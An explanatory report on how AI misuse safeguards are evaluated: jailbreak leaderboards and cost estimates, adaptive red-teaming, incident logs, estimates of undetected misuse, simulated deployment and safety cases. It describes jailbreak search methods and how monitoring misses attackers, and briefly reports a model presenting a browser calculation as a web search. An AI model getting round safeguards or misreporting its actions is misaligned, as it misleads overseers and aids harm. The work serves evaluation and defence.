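Developers' own tests rarely let anyone compare companies. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading models and published the results as the AI Security Leaderboard. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the rest were simpler ones with an obvious harmful purpose.

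The team collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each was first tested on eight requests in a domain. Combinations that worked on at least four were tested on another 24, and those that worked on at least half of these were tested on all 72 in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

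| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against the two weaker models, one expert's guidance raised the share of attacks that qualified from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Random and expert-guided attacks tended to succeed in the same domains, so cheap random testing can show where a weak safeguard needs work. A newer version was not always safer. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none were found in Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

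In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI overstates one result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5. The $58 is the average amount spent per jailbreak that worked in at least one domain, and random search found none that qualified in biology.

#### How the cost formula works

Average spending per find does not show what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to an attacker who tries combinations one by one and stops at the first that works reliably. In simplified form, the formula is:

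> cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor

The attacker first tries each combination on eight requests. If it works on at least four, the attacker continues to a total of 103 requests, roughly the number needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The average number of attempts per combination is 8 plus 95 times the share of combinations that pass the first check.

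The number of combinations tried depends on how common reliable jailbreaks are. The duplication factor raises the cost when the successful ones are close copies of each other. In an invented example, each attempt costs $0.05, 10% of combinations pass the first check, one in 50 proves reliable, and the duplication factor is 1.5. With an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, the cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66.

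For Grok 4.5, this method estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak at $102 to $206 in the four domains where random search found one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. An attacker who skips the first check and runs the full test on everything pays several times more.

The method also changes which domain looks weakest. In FAR.AI's announcement, the average spending per cyber jailbreak in Grok 4.5 is $24, the lowest of any domain. Under the stop-at-one method, cyber is the most expensive of the four, at $206. This may be because the cyber jailbreaks were numerous but similar, or only just reliable enough to count. FAR.AI's ranking of the models is much more robust than any of its cost estimates, since the ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions.

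#### The price when nobody finds a jailbreak

When no jailbreak is found, the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three to set a lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the rule assumes that at most one in 333 would work, which gives a minimum cost of about $14,200.

They describe this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a jailbreak exists. But the formula gives an average cost, and a lucky attacker spends less. If one attack in 333 works, an attacker who tries 100 has a 26% chance of success, at about 30% of the average cost.

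The $14,200 figure also looks less exact than it should. The formula depends on each model's price per attempt and on how the attacker screens combinations. Yet wherever random search found nothing, the published tables give the same bound for all four models, whether or not the attacker screens. Timm and colleagues do not explain why these differences have no effect. The figure is a rough sign that random search was expensive, but it cannot show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

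The cost covers payments for using the model and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The formula leaves out the cost of building those tools, the expert's labour and replacing banned accounts. An attacker without the tools might pay much more, while one who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else might pay almost nothing.

#### Why the biology results may be too good

FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a check against human labels. If it missed them at the same rate in the main test, it would count a biology jailbreak that worked every time as working on about 48 of 72 requests, short of the 54 required. The jailbreak would reach 54 by chance less than one time in ten.

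The miss rate may be lower for very effective jailbreaks, whose answers tend to be more complete. The ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 also show that the threshold could be reached. But the absence of universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that its biology safeguards are strong. In cyber, the grader missed 11.4%, so a jailbreak needed a true success rate of about 85% to register at 75%.

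This matters less for the comparison between the strongest and weakest models. Reviewers read 100 responses from each of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found no real breaks, so the grader could not have missed any in that sample.

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, does not appear to have replied publicly.

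### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks the same summer that UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The results probably differ mainly because FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to their target. It fixed every attack in advance, including any follow-up messages, which stayed the same whatever the model answered. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later version because searching against each model would have cost too much at this scale, but they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

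UK AISI could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers get a weaker signal, since they can usually tell only whether a request went through. A combination lock shows how much extra feedback can help. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so someone who can only try whole combinations will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, 40 attempts are enough.

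The tests also measured different kinds of help. FAR.AI scored written answers to chat messages, whereas UK AISI tested long tasks in which the model used tools. And FAR.AI tested Sol in mid-July, by which time OpenAI may already have fixed the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although UK AISI had broken an earlier configuration of its safeguards in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. The comparison is rough because OpenAI updated the safeguards in between, but it shows why $14,200 shouldn't be treated as the minimum cost of breaking a model.

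Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against very well-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days trying to apply it to Fable 5's style of safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single requests. An outside team using a published method may lack its inventors' experience, so this result, too, is specific to the attackers.

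FAR.AI presents its leaderboard as a minimum standard, which is the right way to use it. A regulator can conclude that a model's safeguards are poor if attacks assembled from public techniques break them for a few hundred dollars. But if all those attacks fail, the regulator still needs tests by skilled people who can change their approach.

### Getting a clean result from a weak safeguard

A developer that wants its safeguard to pass can hire weak attackers. The hours reported in a summary do not reveal this, and the attackers' CVs may not either. One way to test the attackers is to have them also attack an older system with known weaknesses, without telling them what those are. If they break the old system in three hours but fail against the new one after 100, they have shown that they can find jailbreaks and that the new safeguard is harder to break. If they fail against both, their failure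 against the new one is weak evidence that the safeguard works. Anthropic's comparison of its attacking agent on three models uses this method, although an outsider would need to repeat it with an attacker that Anthropic had not used in development.

A two-day test cannot show whether a safeguard holds for a week, and testers may spend the first day setting up tools. Testers who have worked on a developer's earlier models start faster. OpenAI says its four private red teams, which began work on GPT-5.6 on June 3 and continued for more than a month, had built up this experience over many launches. A failure to find a jailbreak is more informative when the testers are experienced, but testers who return for every launch may keep looking in the same places.

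A developer can also repeat a short test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a weak safeguard has a 30% chance of surviving any one round. Over five independent rounds, it has an 83% chance of surviving at least once, and a developer that reports only that round can truthfully say that testers found nothing. Reporting every round, including those before the latest fixes, protects against this. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that UK AISI succeeded in all of its rounds, because it could have written only that it had addressed the reported jailbreaks.

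A developer has the most latitude in defining success, since it can choose the definition after seeing what the attackers found. Anthropic's bounty required the model to do the key intellectual work, which makes sense because it stops people from claiming a prize for another model's exploit. Applied too strictly, this rule could exclude an attack in which two models each supply something the other would not.

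A regulator can reduce this problem by having an outside body set the tasks, the scoring rules and the number of hours before testing starts. The testers should report partial successes as well as complete ones. A report on Fable 5 that covered only universal jailbreaks would have recorded UK AISI's first few days of testing as a failure, even though its testers had found partial jailbreaks.

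## Incident logs and misuse found in live traffic

An incident log is a developer's record of how people actually misused its models. Unlike red-team results, it doesn't depend on how well testers imitate real attackers. But it contains only the misuse that the developer noticed, so a short log can mean either that the safeguards work or that the monitoring misses misuse.

### From misuse to a published number

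Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, includes several cases in which criminals stole a company's API key and used it to get a model's help with breaking into networks. To the developer, such requests seem to come from the key's legitimate owner. If the developer doesn't store that company's inputs and outputs, investigators may later have little to read.

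Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* names four ways misuse comes to the developer's attention: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A flagged case may still not be reviewed further. OpenAI writes that accounts above certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. The thresholds differ between products and change over time, so investigators can receive more cases even when the amount of misuse hasn't changed.

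The investigator must also decide how to count and classify the case. If the criminal used 40 accounts, the log could show 40 incidents or one. If the break-in ended in extortion, it could go under cybercrime or fraud. Finally, the company chooses which cases to publish.

Suppose people run 1,000 malicious campaigns on a model in a year. The developer's tools flag 400, investigators review 200 of those and confirm 120, and the company publishes seven. Readers see seven detailed accounts of successful detection and nothing about the 600 campaigns the tools missed.

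A rising count is just as hard to interpret. If 1,000 campaigns take place one year and the developer confirms 20% of them, it logs 200. If 800 take place the next year and it confirms 50%, it logs 400. The count has doubled even though the number of campaigns has fallen by a fifth.

### What the threat reports contain

Developers' threat reports consist mostly of case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, has seven cases, including romance scams and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, has two cases, as does *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, both also by OpenAI. The drop from seven cases to two is not evidence of a change in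 the amount of misuse, because OpenAI chose the subject of each report.

The reports are good evidence of how people misuse models, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. The February and June reports mostly give the number of banned accounts as a "cluster" or a "small set". Neither gives the total number of accounts OpenAI investigated or the amount of traffic it monitored.

Evidence of harm is often thin too. One scam network in the February report may have dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and taken thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI based this mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign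 had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Someone reading only a log of refusals would have counted this case as a success, and OpenAI learned otherwise only because the user came back.

Anthropic's September 2026 report has more technical detail. It covers seven kinds of harm, and Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but the report is about disrupted operations, so this doesn't measure how often it succeeds. However, the report also includes unflattering details that Anthropic had little to gain from publicising, such as one group's theft of more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

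Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. The low number of cases is only weak evidence that Fable's safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available to the public for about two of the nine months covered, and attackers who got past its safeguards might also have escaped detection.

Anthropic doesn't systematically give the dates of the first misuse, the first flag and the ban, so readers mostly can't tell how long detection took. It does mention that attackers used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and that a political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The dates matter because an attack can be over quickly. In one of the break-ins, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban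 the next day would have protected only later victims.

#### Millions of bans

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. Its *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the first half of 2025. Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

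Attackers may have become much more active, but the company may also have gained users, improved its detection or removed a few huge networks of automated accounts. It doesn't say how many accounts it had in total. It also doesn't divide the bans by type of harm, so readers can't tell how many of the 11.4 million involved people trying to make bombs.

The stated grounds for a ban have also changed. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy. The 2026 page adds breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves, so the total could include harmless users in unsupported countries. This change probably doesn't explain the jump to 11.4 million, since Anthropic had already widened the wording when it reported the 1.45 million figure.

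Appeals give a little information about mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed 4% of the bans that users appealed in late 2024 and 11% in early 2026. Either more of the appealed bans were wrong or reviewers had become more lenient. Users didn't appeal 96.5% of the bans in early 2026, so the 42,000 reversals, which were 0.4% of all bans, don't show the overall error rate.

#### A trend that better detection could produce

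In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations.

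That may be right, and they also saw more attackers asking for help once inside a network. But better detection could produce the same figures. For every low-risk account, there were about 0.5 riskier ones in the first period and about 1.3 in the second. If Anthropic had become two and a half times better at finding the riskier accounts, and no better at finding the others, the share would have risen by about this much with no change in misuse. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed.

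The 832 accounts are only those for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques, so careful attackers who left few traces are probably under-represented. The scores also rely partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which can't score activity they don't recognise.

### Estimating what nobody detected

#### Random samples

The simplest check is to read a random sample of traffic, including conversations that no detector flagged. This works for common misuse. If reviewers read 20,000 conversations and find 20 scams, the true rate is probably between 12 and 31 per 20,000. For misuse that occurs once in 10 million conversations, they would have to read about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Reading so many private conversations would also be hard to justify to users.

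Reviewers are more likely to find misuse if they read a larger share of the traffic that looks suspicious, then correct for this oversampling when they estimate the total. Suppose a monitor gives 100,000 of 10 million conversations a raised risk score. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and find ten cases of misuse, which implies about 200 in that group. They also read 5,000 of the other 9.9 million and find none. By the rule of three, the second group could still contain up to 5,940 cases. The sample therefore gives a useful estimate only of misuse that looks suspicious, with almost no information about the rest.

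#### Planted cases

A developer can also have testers plant cases of misuse in live traffic without telling the people who monitor it. If the monitoring catches 40 of 100 planted cases, its detection rate for cases like them is about 40%, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points. If the log for the same period contains 80 real cases of that kind, the true total is probably about 200, with a margin of error from 160 to 260.

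Planted cases can also show where misuse gets missed. Suppose the tools flag 70 of the 100 planted cases, and reviewers open 50 of those and judge 40 to be misuse. The tools would have missed 30 cases and the review process another 30, so a better classifier would address only half of the misses. Because the testers know when each case began, they can also measure the time to detection exactly.

The 40% detection rate applies only to cases like the planted ones. If real attackers hide better, the true rate is lower. Employees who write test cases tend to think of the same attacks as the employees who build the detectors, so outside red teams should write some of the cases. The planted accounts also need ordinary-looking histories, because a new account that immediately asks for ransomware is too easy to spot.

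#### Two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same method works with two detectors. Suppose one flags 200 accounts, another flags 150, and 60 accounts appear on both lists. The second detector found 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all malicious accounts, its 150 flags imply a total of 500:

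> estimated total = (flags from A × flags from B) / flags in common = (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

Together the detectors found 290 different accounts (200 + 150 − 60), which leaves about 210 of the estimated 500 undetected. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be anywhere from about 420 to 580.

The formula assumes that being caught by one detector makes an account no more or less likely to be caught by the other. Detectors usually miss the same kinds of attackers, which makes the estimate too low. If another 300 attackers use stolen keys that neither detector can recognise, the true total is 800, but the formula still gives 500. The estimate can also be too high, for example when one detector looks for malware and the other for propaganda, because they will flag few of the same accounts however good they are. Before applying the formula, the developer has to remove false alarms, since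 innocent accounts that only one detector flagged would inflate the total.

Security firms could serve as a second detector, because they see attacks from the victims' side. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. But developers and security firms exchange tips. If a firm's tip leads a developer to an account, that account will appear on both lists, which artificially lowers the estimate of unseen accounts. The developer should count only the accounts it had flagged before the tip arrived.

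### OpenAI's simulated deployment

Logs record misuse after release, but OpenAI also tries to forecast how often a new model will break its content rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had Sol write a new one. A model then graded the new answers. From those grades, OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with Sol would break its harassment policy.

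Simulating deployment avoids a weakness of ordinary refusal tests, whose requests are much harder than those in typical traffic. It also makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found that a detector classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and about 99% or more of traditional tests.

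OpenAI's reported median error of 1.2-fold comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with what it had produced. It is not the error of the GPT-5.6 forecast. The comparison tests whether the simulation reproduces known behaviour, but leaves out the main difficulty of forecasting, which is that people may use a new model differently. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method.

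Forecasts for older models were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across several releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2. Simulations also underestimated harassment violations, predicting 38.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1, compared with 70.4 in real use, and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, compared with 56.0. If the current method underestimated Sol's rate by the same factor, the true rate would be about 16, not 8.6.

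Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results, which protects against choosing a method because it happens to fit them. By their main statistical measure, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But it came closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, so it is most useful as a warning of large changes.

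Grader errors can also distort such low rates. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000, it adds ten false violations per 100,000 turns, more than the entire rate of 8.6. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Comparing two models with the same grader reduces this problem. In that comparison, OpenAI expects Sol to produce about as many violations overall as GPT-5.5.

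#### Why it misses catastrophic misuse

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the simulation did include it, the estimated rate would be very uncertain.

More data would not fix all of the simulation's limits. The simulation regenerates one answer, whereas an attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. The old conversations it uses contain attacks aimed at the old model and can't include misuse of abilities that only the new model has. The GPT-5.6 forecast covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, a setting that a careful criminal would turn off. It therefore leaves out coding tools and API access, which serious attackers may prefer. At Anthropic,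 80% of the malicious accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code.

The forecast, like OpenAI's refusal scores, leaves out the classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the safeguards together would stop a determined attacker.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead of private data. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI traffic. That would be accurate enough for an outsider to notice if a developer's forecast for a common violation were ten times too low.

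### What Facebook's figures left out

Meta, which owns Facebook, reports a "proactive rate" for harmful content, which is the share of the posts it acted against that it found before a user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook in mid-2021, the rate was above 97%. The calculation leaves out posts that nobody found, so a high rate doesn't show that Facebook caught most of the hate speech. If a site has 10,000 hateful posts, finds and removes 97 itself, and removes three more after users complain, its proactive rate is 97% even though 9,900 of the posts are still there.

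In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken. In one, an engineer estimated that the company's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 2% of the views of hate speech. A later internal estimate was 3–5%. Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure, since it also shows suspect posts to fewer people. It pointed to prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech, which was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half in three quarters.

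A site can have little hate speech, remove only a small part of it, and still find nearly all of what it removes before anyone complains, so these figures can all be true at once. Prevalence is the most useful for judging what users are exposed to, because Meta estimates it from a random sample of views, which includes posts that its detectors missed. If five in 10,000 views are of hate speech, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 50. Attempts to build weapons with an AI model are far too rare to estimate this way.

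A group of academics appointed by Facebook reported in 2019 on whether its metrics were sensible. The accounting firm EY later used Meta's own definitions to check its figures for the last quarter of 2021 and the internal controls behind them, and found the figures fairly stated. Such an audit can confirm that a company calculated its proactive rate correctly, but a reader could still mistake that rate for the share of all hate speech caught.

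A proactive rate would be even more misleading for AI developers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with reports from users. Other people can see and report a hateful post, but often only the attacker sees a conversation about malware. Attackers won't report themselves, and their victims rarely know which model helped, so a developer's proactive rate for cyber misuse could be close to 100% even if the developer missed almost all of the misuse.

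### Making a log look good

The easiest way for a developer to record fewer incidents is to monitor less. A developer that stopped monitoring would record none, while one with excellent monitoring might record thousands. An official who ranked companies by their incident counts would penalize the one that monitors better. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents don't solve this problem, because developers can't report incidents they haven't detected.

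A narrow definition has a similar effect. If an incident requires confirmed harm to a victim, OpenAI's scam cases might not qualify, because OpenAI could not verify the losses. A developer can also count a network of 500 accounts as one incident, or file a break-in under "terms of service". Developers can do all of this without making a false statement. Some may prefer a large number because it makes enforcement look vigorous, and they can get one by banning millions of automated accounts for spam.

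A company can choose case studies that make its safeguard look effective, publishing the operations it stopped early and leaving out those it learned about from victims. Committing to a publication rule in advance can reduce this bias. For example, the company could publish every case above a certain severity, or a random sample of all confirmed cases with the details that would identify victims removed.

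For an auditor to check a log, each entry needs to record:

- the dates of the first known misuse, the first flag, the start of the review and the ban;
- how the case came to light, and whether an outside tip came before the developer's own flag;
- the model version, the access route, and what each safeguard did with the requests;
- what help the model actually gave, and what evidence there is of harm elsewhere;
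- the accounts involved, and the reasons for treating them as one operation or several;
- the definition of an incident that applied at the time, with any later change to the entry preserved alongside the original.

The log also has to include the flags reviewers dismissed, because an auditor who sees only confirmed cases can't find the ones that were wrongly dismissed. For each product, it needs totals for the traffic the developer monitored and the traffic it could not read. The auditor can then recheck a random sample of dismissed flags, calculate rates instead of counts, and check how many planted cases reached the log.

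## From test results to a claim about risk

A red team that needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak has measured how hard the safeguard is to break, but not how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how long they would keep trying, how much the model would help them and how much damage they would do. Forty hours may deter someone who is curious, but would barely delay someone who plans to spend a year on an attack. Refusal rates, recall and incident counts also leave out most of these factors.

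Many tests also cover only part of a product. For example, OpenAI left out the classifiers when it tested GPT-5.6 against attack strategies that adapt over a conversation, and it calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

A safety case connects such results to harm. The developer states how much risk it will accept, breaks the claim that its model stays below that level into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the level matters because a developer with a threshold for how well safeguards must perform can decide openly whether to release a model. A developer can sometimes argue instead that its model is too weak to help with a serious attack. OpenAI can't easily argue this for its three GPT-5.6 models, because it treats them all as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

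### UK AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards set out five steps and come with a template of questions for developers. A developer about to release a model that could help with cyberattacks would apply the steps as follows.

1. It states what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, preferably with the attackers and assumptions named.
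2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attacks change.
3. It gathers evidence from red teams, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of this evidence or assess what the developer has produced.
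4. It plans when and how to test again.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, writes down why, and shows this justification to outsiders who can criticise it. It may also publish a redacted version.

The last step sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. No current safeguard meets a literal requirement to "prevent" misuse, since UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards on every system it has tested. The developer therefore has to say how much misuse it would tolerate.

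### An example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could do this. Three of the six authors work at UK AISI. The developer's main claim is that its AI assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, T, which it could express in deaths or dollars per year. Three smaller claims support it:

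- the assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to harm;
- the safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk from that help below T;
- the safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safety case therefore depends heavily on its first claim, which rules out any serious danger from experts and governments. A developer whose model could also help a trained virologist would need a second safety case.

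#### Measuring the effort

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to harm, and keep it from the people who build the safeguards. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to answer the requests, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant's answer without safeguards. The result for each red teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

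Banning red teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. It tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A second team measures this time by trying to get round the identity checks. For example, if a red teamer fulfils ten requests in five hours but would have lost four accounts, and each new account takes six hours to obtain, the developer counts the ten requests as taking 29 hours.

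#### Turning effort into expected harm

The uplift model uses these curves to estimate harm. In a slightly simplified notation, the risk in any scenario is:

> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The chance of success after working for time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the second of these uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. This is presumably a misprint, since it would give every working safeguard a negative uplift.)

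Safeguards enter the model as lost time:

> p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. Evading safeguards adds E(r) days. If 90 requests take 30 days and evasion takes another 60, a novice has the same chance of success after 90 days with safeguards as after 30 days without them.

Clymer and colleagues give no values for a or D, so the figures below are based on invented values: ten attempts a year, $1 billion of damage per success, and two days of evasion for each day of useful requests.

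| How long the novice persists | Attempts per year | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| 9 months | 1 | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The safeguards stop the first group completely, because a month with safeguards amounts to ten days of useful work and the paper assumes nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. Over a year, the expected number of successes is 0.01 without AI, 0.44 with the assistant but no safeguards, and 0.09 with safeguards. With safeguards, the uplift is therefore 0.08 successes, or $80 million a year, compared with $430 million without them.

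The estimated uplift is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If one of the six novices who give up after a month instead persisted for nine, the estimate would rise from $80 million to $130 million, even though the safeguards had not changed.

The shape of the evasion curve matters even more. In the example, every day of requests requires two days of evasion, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can then make requests without further evasion. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. That would delay a months-long attempt by less than a day, so a novice who could match those experts would cause nearly the full $430 million of expected damage. A novice who needed 20 times as long would lose three 40-hour weeks, which would deter some people but not the most persistent.

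The safety case therefore depends heavily on what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. The hypothetical developer retrains its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. Attackers would spend most of every working day on evasion if each update made them search for another six hours, but almost no time on it if the updates failed to block small variations on those jailbreaks.

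#### Monitoring and the one-month deadline

A risk estimate made before release can soon become too low, because many more people start looking for jailbreaks and sharing them after release. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps its red team working for as long as the assistant is available. The team can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. If the risk model forecasts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary.

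In a simulation used to test the deadline, novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk then rises gradually because each novice still has work to do. It takes three months to reach the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month keeps the risk below it.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one month starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has about two months to notice it. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the developer notices, the response will come too late.

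The result is also sensitive to the number of attempts. The table shows what happens if the developer has underestimated that number, given the $80 million uplift from the example, a threshold of $160 million, and a risk that rises in a straight line to that threshold over three months.

| True attempts per year | Uplift before the jailbreak | Time until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $80 million | 3 months |
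| 15 | $120 million | 1 month |
| 20 | $160 million | None |

With 15 attempts instead of ten, the developer has no time to spare, and with 20 the assistant should not have been on the market. Testing the safeguards would not reveal that ten was too low. The simulation also assumes that news of a working jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic.

Three months is also far too long for some harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Many cyberattacks are fast-moving, including the three-hour cloud break-in described in Anthropic's threat report. This kind of safety case is better suited to biological weapons, which Anthropic assumes would take an attacker weeks or months of queries.

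### How much of this can anyone know?

Tests supply the evasion curves, but people have to estimate much of the rest. Seven of the evidence entries in the safety case outline rely on expert assessment, including the one for the uplift model's parameters. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none and that developers can choose cautious values, but they warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf" and needlessly burden companies.

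Their reply is convincing when the model is used for comparisons. In the worked example, safeguards cut the expected number of successes by about 80%, from 0.44 to 0.09, and that percentage is the same for ten attempts a year or a thousand. A developer can therefore use the model to decide whether faster patching would do more good than stricter identity checks, even without knowing how many attackers there are. But whether $80 million is the right figure depends entirely on the number of attempts and the damage from each, so the model gives much weaker support to a claim that risk is below a fixed threshold.

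A year without any successes is almost no evidence that the developer's estimate was right. The chance of such a year is 91% if the true rate with safeguards is 0.09 successes a year, and still 64% if the rate is five times as high. Developers can check some of the inputs in other ways, for example by giving novices a harmless task of similar difficulty and comparing those who have the assistant with those who don't. That would improve the success curves, but not the estimate of how many people want to cause a catastrophe.

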